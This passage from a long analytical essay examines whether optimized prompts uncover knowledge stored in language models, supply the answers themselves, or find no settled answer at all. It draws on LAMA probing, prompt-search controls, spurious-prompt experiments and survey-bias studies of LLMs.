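A ratio above 1 in tokens therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the text. The news sentences make the result credible, because they are also predictable English and the search never compressed them. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured length in tokens because lawyers and judges can understand them easily. They also tried a stricter threshold, which counts a text as memorized only if the prompt compresses it better than SMAZ, an ordinary compression program for short texts. Many fewer texts met that threshold.

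A high ratio of output to prompt also doesn't always mean the model memorized the output. A chat model told to "count from 1 to 1000" will write thousands of tokens in response to a handful, but it need not have memorized the sequence, because it can work out each number from the one before. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave such cases aside as a gray area, since they are mainly interested in copyright. It is fairly clear that this prompt elicits rather than induces, because it doesn't contain the sequence. But it elicits the model's ability to count, not a stored text.

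The measure can also detect information that a model has stopped giving in its ordinary answers. Researchers trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then trained it to forget 5 percent of this material. After 16 steps, the model could not reproduce any of the forgotten answers exactly when asked the questions, but short optimized prompts still produced a considerable share of them. Since the authors are fictional, this information almost certainly came from the earlier training.

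### Facts that newer models know but do not state

BERT is very small by current standards, and it was never trained to answer questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for latent knowledge in three newer models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. One set of rankings used the model's outputs, such as the probability it assigns to each answer. Another used a simple classifier, trained on other questions, that reads the model's internal activity.

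The internal ranking was better in every comparison, by 40 percent on average. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent. Gemma 2 never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", but the classifier ranked it first.

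The classifier learned from examples, so it raises the same concern as an optimized prompt, though Gekhman and colleagues chose relations whose answers are hard to guess. However, they used only one wording per question. Their result suggests that the model has stored knowledge for a better prompt to find, but not that any prompt would find it.

A more direct test is to add text that contains no information about the questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with answering immediately, accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of factual questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. Nobody had selected the filler by its score, and it supplied no facts, so the additional correct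 answers must have come from the weights.

This is probably because each extra token lets the model do more computation before it answers. Repeating "Let me think." many times helped more than including it once, although on one of the sets the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens. An optimized prompt might therefore help partly because it is longer, regardless of its content.

Related facts helped more than filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers took the facts from its reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest as a prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly. All of these facts had come from the model itself, so this is a very clear case of eliciting stored knowledge.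 Recalling facts this way also carries a risk, because reasoning that contained a false fact was less likely to end in a correct answer, even when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps mainly with facts that a model has already encoded. When models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed to recall a fact directly, reasoning recovered it 40 to 65 percent of the time if the model had encoded it and 5 to 20 percent of the time if it had not. Direct recall also failed more often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. It could directly recall 63 percent of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 85 percent of the popular ones.

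Ordinary rewording, however, made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests across 13 models, which casts doubt on whether LPAQA's gains would carry over to current models. The tests did not include optimized prompts, and they compared overall performance under a wording close to the source and a more natural one, so gains on some facts could have canceled losses on others. Still, recall in these models seems to depend less on finding the right phrase than on giving the model enough context or computation. Youssef and colleagues mention that paraphrases may have helped older models because they resembled the training text. That would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that the original context helps, but it can't easily explain why AutoPrompt's strings work, since they resemble almost nothing a person would write.

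### What the argument assumes

Unless the added text is meaningless filler, the uncovering view assumes that nobody could guess the held-out answers from the examples used in the search. As Zhong and colleagues put it, learning that Dante was born in Florence should tell you nothing about where John Donne was born. But hundreds of examples can show which answers are common, as they did with jazz, and perhaps which kinds of names go with which answers.

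A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts and gives the most common answer to everything else, which is right in a share g of cases. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g).

OptiPrompt has an accuracy of 48.6 percent and a g of 22.0 percent, which gives a k of about 34 percent. The human-written prompts scored 31.1 percent without using any examples. On these assumptions, only about 3 points of OptiPrompt's 17.5-point gain are newly uncovered knowledge.

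This is probably too harsh, because some of the correct answers to the human-written prompts were also guesses. For instance, BERT tends to predict that people with Italian-sounding names were born in Rome. Zhong and colleagues found that part of the gain remains on facts their controls could not guess, but they also found that OptiPrompt succeeds with random weights on many relations besides musical genre.

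## The case that the search supplies the answer

Many of LAMA's held-out answers are easy to guess. Zhong and colleagues showed this in 2021 with two simple programs that contained no language model. They learned only from the facts that AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt use in their searches.

For each relation, the first program always gave the most common answer among the training facts, and it got 17.3 percent of the test facts right. Some answers are very common. "Antarctica" is the answer to 72 percent of the test questions about continents, and "French" to 60 percent of those about native languages.

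The second program, a Naive Bayes classifier, also looked at the words in the subject's name. It gave each possible answer o the score

P(o) × P(o | w₁) × … × P(o | wₙ)

and chose the answer with the highest score. Here P(o) is how common the answer is for that relation, and P(o | w) reflects how often it goes with the word w in the training facts. This program got 24.6 percent right overall and 62.0 percent on manufacturers, because it had learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. It also seems to have learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. With the human-written sentences, BERT scored only 6.5 points more than this program.

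### Searching networks that know nothing

The training facts contain useful patterns, but a prompt might not be able to use them. To test this, Zhong and colleagues ran the searches on two damaged versions of BERT. The random-model control is the network of random weights on which OptiPrompt matched the odd genre prompt, and any success with it comes from the search. The random-embedding control randomizes only the vectors that represent words. The rest of BERT is intact, which makes the network easier to steer, but it can no longer connect what it learned to particular words.

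OptiPrompt got about 17 percent of the test facts right with the random model and about 20 percent with random embeddings, mostly by giving one common answer to every question in a relation. It also picked up some patterns in names. With random embeddings, it correctly named the organization a subject belongs to 45.8 percent of the time. The most common answer accounts for only 2.2 points of that, so OptiPrompt may have found the rule about football.

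With the real BERT, AutoPrompt exploited the training facts heavily. For six relations, its prompts produced the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. The random controls showed little of this, as AutoPrompt got about 4 percent with random embeddings and nothing with the random model. The likely reason is that BERT has learned which words go together, so putting "acid" in a prompt can make it predict "jazz", while in a random network "acid" doesn't favor any related word. A search can therefore use a model's knowledge of English to supply an answer about a musician, and the random-model control will miss this.

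OptiPrompt also missed some patterns in the training facts. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the random model on those facts, it got 70.2 percent of manufacturers right, compared with 8.9 percent for OptiPrompt. The controls therefore give only a minimum for what a search can supply.

### The same answer for everyone

LAMA also includes questions about what office various people held. AutoPrompt found the prompt "X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", and BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. This was correct 27.2 percent of the time, compared with 8.0 percent for the human-written sentence, "X has the position of ___". The search raised the score by finding a way to make BERT say "bishop", though by the usual reading of LAMA scores it had uncovered the careers of about 170 more people. OptiPrompt got the same 27.2 percent from a model with random weights.

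Readable prompts can also have this problem. LPAQA's prompt for the same relation is "X has the position of a ___", which adds one word to the human-written sentence. With that word, BERT answered "bishop" 50.9 percent of the time instead of 9.5 percent, and its accuracy doubled to 16.1 percent. A reader comparing the two sentences would not suspect that LPAQA's version contains information about the answers.

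Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that the human-written prompt for where people worked, "x used to work in y", scored 11 percent with a larger version of BERT, while "x was born in y", from LPAQA's collection, scored 40 percent. Many people do work near their birthplace, so some of this gain could reflect real knowledge. But when they ran the prompts with the name blanked out, BERT's favored answers were much closer to the test's overall mix of answers under "was born in" than under "used to work in", so the higher-scoring prompt also had default guesses that better suited the test.

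### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues split the test facts into easy and hard ones to see how much guessing contributes. A fact is easy if the Naive Bayes classifier gets it right, or if one of the damaged versions of BERT does after fine-tuning on the training facts. The rest are hard. The table gives the percentage of each group that BERT got right.

| Prompt | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
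|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beat the human-written prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts, which a program could guess without any of BERT's knowledge, and by 2.4 points on hard ones. When the two groups are weighted by size, the easy facts account for roughly five sixths of AutoPrompt's gain and a little under two thirds of OptiPrompt's.

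The hard column also contains the best evidence for the uncovering view. OptiPrompt's advantage there is 8.7 points, or about 2,000 facts that none of the guessing programs got right. For example, OptiPrompt correctly placed the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup's work in Oslo, while LPAQA's prompt led to "London", the most common answer, and AutoPrompt's led to "Copenhagen". An easy fact can still be one that BERT knows. The human-written sentences used no training facts and still got 41.5 percent of the easy ones right, and BERT presumably knew that BMW makes the BMW E9.

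The three programs may have missed some patterns, as with the hard genre facts. The split also can't show why BERT got any particular answer right, as Zhong and colleagues point out. BERT might name the right city because the city is a common answer, because the name sounds Norwegian, or because it has stored something about Hagerup himself.

Some of the gain on hard facts also comes from the form of the answer. The human-written prompt for citizenship is "X is ___ citizen", which an English speaker would complete with "Norwegian". The answer key has "Norway", so the prompt scored zero on 966 facts. LPAQA's "X is a citizen of ___" scored 41.5 percent. BERT's answer "submarines" was also marked wrong because the key had "submarine". A search that fixes the citizenship prompt supplies the grammar but elicits the country from the model. Citizenship alone accounts for about a tenth of OptiPrompt's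 advantage on hard facts.

An optimized prompt can also raise a model's score while hiding some of what the model knows. When BERT was tested on which instruments musicians play, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both scored about three times as high as the human-written sentence, and both got about 88 percent of the easy facts right. On the hard facts, the human-written sentence got 7.5 percent right, AutoPrompt 0.8 percent and OptiPrompt 1.4 percent. AutoPrompt's prompt nearly always produced "piano", regardless of the musician.

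### Tests without a common answer

Another way to remove guessing is to change the test. Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but every answer to a relation appears equally often. The five most common answers cover 48 percent of LAMA and 8 percent of WIKI-UNI. BERT's answers stayed almost as concentrated, with its five most frequent making up 58 percent of its output on LAMA and 52 percent on WIKI-UNI. With the human-written prompts, its accuracy fell from 30.4 to 16.5 percent. Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT is mostly guessing, with some guidance from the subject's name. That conclusion is a little strong, because a balanced test contains more obscure answers, and BERT may have learned fewer of them.

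Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, compared the four kinds of prompt on both tests. They restricted BERT to answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace, which should remove much of the problem with the form of the answer. They also tried to subtract each prompt's own preferences. For example, "___ is affiliated with the ___ religion" makes BERT answer "Christian" with a probability of about 90 percent before anyone has named a person or people. Xu and colleagues took the vector that BERT computes for this empty prompt just before it chooses a word, and subtracted it from the vector for the full question:

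V(corrected) = V(prompt with the name) − V(prompt with a blank).

For "Albanians", the answer then changed from "Christian" to "Muslim", which the test counts as correct.

| Prompt | LAMA, favorite answer only | LAMA, corrected | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 5.2 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| LPAQA | 6.4 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5 | 33.4 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
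| OptiPrompt | 16.5 | 34.1 | 23.1 | 25.7 |

The first column of figures is the accuracy of always giving the answer that the empty prompt favors. The correction cut OptiPrompt's lead over the human-written sentences on LAMA from about 12 points to 1.7. On WIKI-UNI, its corrected lead was 1.5 points. With two larger models, its corrected lead was 2 to 6 points across the two tests. So the search does seem to uncover something, but far less than its uncorrected LAMA score suggests.

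The last two columns complicate both views. The correction raised the human-written prompts' score on WIKI-UNI from 20.0 to 24.2 percent, so BERT had stored facts that the plain sentences failed to elicit, as the uncovering view holds. But removing the bias from those sentences brought out more of these facts than the best search, OptiPrompt, did without the correction.

### Prompts about something else

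Current chat models follow instructions and write whole replies instead of filling in a blank, so a prompt search has many more ways to influence them. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that are unrelated to a task but change how well a model performs it.

Their search begins with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion weights, which writes 24 candidate prompts. Its instructions forbid it to mention the task or give advice such as checking the result. A filter then rejects any candidate with a forbidden word, such as "number" or "calculate" for mathematics. The model under test uses each remaining prompt to answer a fresh batch of training questions and some questions from earlier rounds. Qwen3.5-27B then receives the five prompts that scored best and writes 24 variations on them. After three rounds of variation, they use a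 validation set to choose among the leading prompts and test the winner on held-out questions.

One winning prompt casts the model as an archivist who burns a scroll until a single mark survives. The model must use few words and must not describe the smoke. With this prompt, Qwen3.5-27B solved 92 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 83 percent both when told to think step by step and when given a prompt from PromptWizard, an optimizer that is allowed to write about the task.

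Batorski and colleagues tested four models on seven sets of questions covering mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and short mysteries. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Best of seven standard prompts | PromptWizard | Spurious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

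Only the two larger models did better with spurious prompts than with the best standard prompt, and not on every task. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, OLMo scored 81 percent with its spurious prompt and 86 percent when told to think step by step. The prompts also transferred poorly between tasks. On school mathematics problems, OLMo scored 14 percent with its prompt for medical questions and 90 percent with its mathematics prompt. This may be partly because the medical questions are multiple choice, and a prompt written for option letters is poorly suited to numerical answers.

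When the same search instead rewarded choosing the first option, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A on about 99 percent or more of the questions in each of three multiple-choice sets. With a direct command to always pick the first answer, it did so on 89 to 92 percent. Prompts that openly asked for option A were not allowed, but the ones the search found come very close. One describes a cave in which only the first breath makes a visible cloud, uses the words "first" and "initial" seven times, and ends with a request for the letter of the first breath.

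The results for wrong answers are weaker than they look. One prompt describes a loom on which the thread that fits the pattern is a trap. With prompts of this kind, Qwen3.5-27B was wrong on 72 percent of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Random guessing would be wrong 75 percent of the time, so the prompts may have stopped the model from using its knowledge without steering it toward wrong answers in particular. On OpenBookQA, which also has four options, the model was wrong 81 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing and far worse than its usual error rate of about 5 percent.

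There is hardly any evidence of steering toward prime numbers. The search produced a prompt that asks for a result nobody could arrange in rows or split into smaller pieces. The four models vary widely in ability, yet all gave a prime number as the answer to 14 to 15 percent of the school mathematics problems. We would expect this if the prompts had no effect and about 15 percent of the answers were prime anyway. A direct command raised the figure to 66 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

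### Did the prompts trigger existing abilities?

Batorski and colleagues suggest that features with no connection to a task can steer a model's reasoning. A simpler explanation for the gains in accuracy is that the models could already do the tasks and the standard prompts were holding them back.

Alibaba's Qwen team reports that its Qwen3.5-27B model scores 86.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 85.5 percent on the Diamond subset of GPQA. With spurious prompts, the model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54.4 percent on GPQA. When asked to think step by step, it scored only 41.9 percent on MMLU-Pro and 33.3 percent on GPQA, about 44 and 52 points below Qwen's figures. The question sets aren't identical, but that could hardly explain gaps this large.

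The probable cause is that Batorski and colleagues stopped every reply after 256 tokens, or about 200 words. A model that reasons step by step about graduate chemistry will often reach that limit before it gives an answer. The spurious prompts mostly ask for brevity in a disguised form. The researchers also searched for one prompt that works on all seven sets of questions, and the best one for Qwen3.5-27B asks for brevity openly. It tells the model to remove all context and justification and give only the result. It averaged 73.3 percent, essentially the same as the seven specialized prompts.

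An experiment with gibberish supports the same conclusion. The researchers had Qwen3.5-27B write prompts made up mostly of strings like "b9#yk-w3", with a few words of English. These raised its GPQA score to 55.2 percent, slightly above the score with the readable prompts. One gibberish prompt includes the English phrases "No extra text", "Stop now" and "Do not write more".

The search could also supply only a little knowledge. The instructions for writing the prompts contain no test questions or answers, so information about the correct answers could enter only through the scores. The scores determined which five prompts survived each round and which one won at the end. These choices, made from a pool of at most 96 prompts, convey fewer than 100 bits. That is far too few to encode the answers to hundreds of new problems, so in these cases the prompt elicited an ability the model already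 had.

This explanation doesn't work for option A. Qwen3.5-27B had no reason to prefer the first answer to a chemistry question until the prompt gave it one, so the prompt induced that choice. The model also chose option A on only 57 percent of GPQA questions with gibberish prompts, compared with nearly 100 percent with readable ones. A few words about stopping early were enough to bring out an ability the model already had, but to make it give a particular answer regardless of the question, the prompt apparently had to convey which answer to give.

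### The size of the answer

Conveying a yes-or-no answer takes only one bit, and conveying a choice among four options takes two. In the car-crash experiment, a single verb changed some students' yes-or-no answers about broken glass.

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) measured how easily a short prompt can control a single token of output. For passages from Wikipedia, a search looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. The search succeeded more than 97 percent of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage. It succeeded at least 85 percent of the time for the 75 tokens that were most likely without the prompt, most of which must have been wrong. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made even some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

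When a search targets one question, finding a prompt that produces the correct word is very weak evidence that the model knew the word, because the same search would probably also have found a prompt that produces a plausible wrong word.

A long and specific answer is another matter. Suppose there are 2ᵇ equally likely answers, and a model has no information about which is correct. If a search can choose among N prompts, those prompts can produce at most N different answers, so

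chance that any of the prompts produces the correct answer ≤ N / 2ᵇ.

This holds even if the model copies its answer from the prompt. The table applies the formula to a search among 96 prompts and to a search among the roughly 2⁷⁴ five-token prompts that BERT's vocabulary allows.

| Answer | Bits | Limit with 96 prompts | Limit with any five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | None | None |
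| One of four options | 2 | None | None |
| A ten-digit number | 33 | 1 in 100 million | None |
| Forty tokens of ordinary English | 160 | Below 1 in 10⁴⁶ | Below 1 in 10²⁵ |

"None" means that the formula allows the search to succeed every time. Five tokens could in principle specify a telephone number but not a paragraph. If a five-token prompt makes a model output a particular forty-token passage, the model must already have contained most of the passage, or at least the means to work it out.

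The number of bits has to reflect how hard the answer is to guess, not its length. "Bishop" would carry nearly 10 bits if a thousand offices were equally common, but in LAMA more than a quarter of the answers are "bishop", so it carries less than 2. For longer texts, Schwarzschild and colleagues mention that one could measure how far another language model compresses the text, provided that model had certainly never seen it in training. Such a model may be hard to find, given current training sets.

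A short prompt can't contain a list of a thousand answers, because even short answers add up. If a model with such a prompt answers a thousand questions correctly, that is evidence that the answers came from the model. This evidence depends on the whole set of answers, so it disappears if the answers are easy to guess or if there is only one question.

The side a long reply takes can also depend on a single bit from the prompt. Suppose a prompt makes a chat model argue in 500 words that a tax is too high. The grammar, economics and examples come mostly from the weights, and no short prompt could have supplied them. But the model could probably have argued the other side equally well at the same length, and the prompt needed only one bit to choose between them. The essay's length is good evidence that the model can argue about taxes, but it doesn't indicate which side the model would have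 taken without the prompt.

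## The case that there is often no settled answer to find

A model that can argue equally well for and against a tax may have no position on it. On this third view, a model has mixed tendencies on many questions, and the prompt determines which tendency produces the answer. Asking whether an optimized prompt revealed or manufactured the model's belief is then a mistake, because the model had no single belief to begin with.

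On this view, the sampling theory of survey answers also applies to models. Like the imaginary respondent with ten considerations, a model would have a probability of saying "yes" that changes with the wording, rather than a settled answer.

### What could play the part of considerations

The most obvious possible reason for a model to lack a settled answer is that its training text conflicts. The model learns to predict what people write, and people write on both sides of most disputes. To predict both sides well, it must have tendencies toward both, and the preceding words make one more likely than the other.

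The characters that a model can imitate are another candidate. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chat model to someone who plays 20 questions without choosing an object. Such a player only has to give answers that fit together, so many objects remain possible, and each answer rules some out. The paper suggests that a model doesn't commit to one character either. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes this as a distribution over possible characters, which the conversation gradually narrows. If so, the question of what the model believed before the prompt has no settled answer, just as no object was settled before the game ended.

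Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested how much giving eight models a character changed their answers to a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or an AI agent didn't affect any of the four scores. Telling it that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes slightly lowered its scores for good and safe. The identities had larger effects on a second survey, about topics such as authority and human nature. So some of these answers depend on the character, but a one-sentence identity doesn't change many of them.

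Later training can also change the mixture. The original version of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained only to predict text, scored within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive". The chat version, which Meta trained further on human preferences, scored significantly lower on all three.

The comparison with people fails in at least two ways. The first is that people's answers vary partly by chance even when the wording stays the same, while a model computes essentially the same probabilities every time it receives the same prompt. Chance enters only when the program uses those probabilities to pick a word. If the model writes out its reasoning first, an early word picked by chance can lead to a different argument and a different answer, which is closer to how people's answers vary.

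A model will also give reasons for its answer, as Zaller and Feldman's respondents did. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that explanations of a model's decisions can easily misrepresent how it reached them.

### Survey questions put to models

If the sampling theory holds for models, wording that reminds people of a consideration should have a similar effect on a model, and typing errors should have almost no effect. A model's answers should also be easiest to shift on questions where it is undecided. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested all three predictions on nine models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5.

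The researchers took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center and made 2,578 pairs, each with an original and a changed version. They used five kinds of change known to affect people's answers, such as reversing the options or using the word "forbidden", and three kinds that scrambled or mistyped letters, which people generally read past. They collected 50 answers to each version.

No model matched the human pattern on all five kinds of change, and the typing errors significantly shifted every model's answers in at least some tests. Unlike people's uncertainty, the models' uncertainty did not consistently predict how far a change would shift their answers. A model's uncertainty was measured by how evenly its answers were spread over the options.

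Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine somewhat newer models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They changed the prompts in ten ways and asked each version 25 times, for 167,400 simulated interviews in total. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last instead of first. The increase ranged from 5 percent to more than twentyfold (for Llama 3.1 8B). But models don't all favor the same position. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* reports that many of 43 models leaned toward whichever answer had the label "A".

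Larger models were steadier when Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the options. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69 percent of the questions and Llama 3.3 70B on 50 percent, while the smallest Llama model never did. But an exact match is a strict test. A respondent with a fixed two-thirds chance of saying "yes" would give the same number of "yes" answers in two sets of 25 only about 12 percent of the time. Some of the small models' low scores may therefore come from random variation rather than the reversed options.

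Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models share people's tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. The test used nine classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence was a definition. One version offered two descriptions to choose from, another asked whether the model agreed with the first description, and another asked whether it disagreed. The table gives the percentage of 3,394 English questions on which each model's answer amounted to accepting the first description.

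| Model | Chose it from two | "Yes", it agrees | "No", it does not disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 67 | 41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 42 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 75 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 38 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 42 | 43 |

A consistent model would have the same figure in all three columns. Braun concludes that in English the models are biased toward the word "no", whatever it means in context. The second column fits this, but the third doesn't, because a general preference for "no" would make the third figure higher than the second. That happened only with GPT-4o, by about two points. The other four models said "yes" too often across the two versions, which looks more like the human tendency to agree. The first column may also be too high, because the neutral question always listed the same description first.

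These questions have correct answers, so inconsistency of this kind is not limited to matters of opinion.

### Personality tests

Personality tests have a standard way to separate a respondent's character from a habit of choosing one end of the scale. They include pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item test of this kind. If F is the average answer to statements that indicate a trait, R the average answer to statements that indicate its opposite, and m the middle of the scale, then

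trait = m + (F − R)/2 and bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with an F of 4 and an R of 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A respondent with an F of 4 and an R of 4 has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only the first kind of statement would give both respondents the same score.

The share of variation across respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between F and R. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among about 21,000 people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounted for 9 percent of the variation among people and 84 percent among models. Across the five traits in the test, bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variation among people and 81 to 90 percent among models.

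This could happen if every model had a definite personality and they were all alike, because the test would then have few real differences to find. But the models' trait scores clustered around the middle of the scale, where a respondent with no trait would also score. The ten proprietary models did better than the open ones. Their typical bias was about the same as an individual person's on two of the five traits and roughly double that on two others.

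Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, asked 13 small models, with up to 14 billion weights, to answer test items while imitating each of five described people. They wrote five equivalent versions of each person's description, the instructions, each test item and the symbols for the answer options, which gave 625 equivalent prompts for each person and item. On a five-point scale, switching from one equivalent prompt to another typically moved the distribution of answers by half a point to a full point.

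In most of the models, changing the instructions or the option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the item or the description of the person. For many items, the four kinds of harmless change together explained more of the variation than the choice of person did. Schwager and colleagues suggest that the models' training to comply with format instructions may compete with the description of the person, but they did not test this. The descriptions may also have contained too little about personality to guide the answers.

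Models do share the human tendency to give socially desirable answers, and it is stronger in larger and newer models. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* compared personality scores when a prompt contained one question and when it contained ten. With ten, the answers moved toward what people consider desirable. This resembles a demand effect, since ten questions make it much more obvious that the prompt is a personality test.

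These experiments are good evidence that many models had no settled answer to the questions, but they fit the sampling theory badly. Much of what changed the answers, at least in the older and smaller models, was not a consideration, because an option's position or a typing error is not a reason to favor one side of an issue.

### Standards for crediting a model with a belief

Unstable answers could also hide a stable belief, as Achen argued about people. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning some pattern in its internal activity that marks statements as true or false. They set four standards for calling such a representation a belief, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

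- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It gives the same result when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and it handles "not" and "and" correctly.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in producing its output.

The standards concern information that guides a model's behavior, not just a disposition to assert something, and they are hard to meet. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined classifiers that other researchers had trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The classifiers were more than 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the classifiers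 had evidently learned to detect something other than truth.

The table applies the standards to a fact and to an opinion, both of which Herrmann and Levinstein use as examples.

| Standard | "Paris is in France" | "Humans have free will" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Can be checked | No agreed answer to check against |
| Coherence | Can be checked with rewordings and negations | Can be checked in the same way |
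| Uniformity | Can be checked against facts on other subjects | A method that works on facts may not carry over |
| Use | Edit the representation and see whether answers about Paris get worse | Edit it and see whether answers about blame or punishment change |

The fact can in principle pass all four tests. Ordinary answers to factual questions already suggest some coherence. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 got 76.3 percent of the original questions right, and its most common answer across several paraphrases of each question was right 73.7 percent of the time. Gains on some questions could be offsetting losses on others in these totals.

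A model's opinion on a contested question such as free will fails the accuracy test only because there is no answer key, which is not evidence that the model lacks an opinion. The more serious difficulty is that on settled facts, what is true is nearly always what most Westerners believe. The two can differ on contested questions, so a method developed on settled facts and then applied to them might detect what people generally think instead of what the model treats as true.

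Coherence is the easiest standard to test on opinions, and models can fail it badly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". It would be hard to say which statement such a model believed.

However, a model can sometimes change its answer without being incoherent. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their models a 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness and care for others, and the models became more likely to endorse determinism. The prompt presented a whole outlook, so it did more than reword the question. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be when its input changes in this way.

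### Answers that stay the same

The case for no settled answer is much weaker for current large models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave three leading models medical cases in which the right decision depends on values. The researchers replaced between 20 and 100 percent of the words in the sentences describing those values, without changing the meaning. On average, fewer than 9 percent of the decisions changed at any level of rewording, compared with 3 percent when the researchers reran the original case, so the rewording accounted for at most about 6 percentage points.

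Models' moral and political answers were also largely consistent across rewordings. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five model families gave the same moral verdict on both paraphrases in at least 90% of pairs. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.79 to 0.97 between answers to two wordings of a political questionnaire, although changing the language shifted some models' scores.

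Some older results also look less chaotic on closer inspection. *The Generation Gap* (2024) asked language models 249 questions from the World Values Survey, using eight prompts, and 56.3 percent of the questions received inconsistent answers. But on 95.5 percent of them, more than half of the answers fell on one option or the options next to it. This standard is generous because an option and its two neighbors can make up three quarters of a four-point scale.

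None of these tests used optimized prompts. They are good evidence that the models had a settled disposition under ordinary wording, and most survey researchers would require no more than that from a person.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Part of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 equivalent prompt templates. Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without reading what it would write. By this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read Gemma 2's written answers and compared them with the correct ones, the standard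 deviation was half a point.

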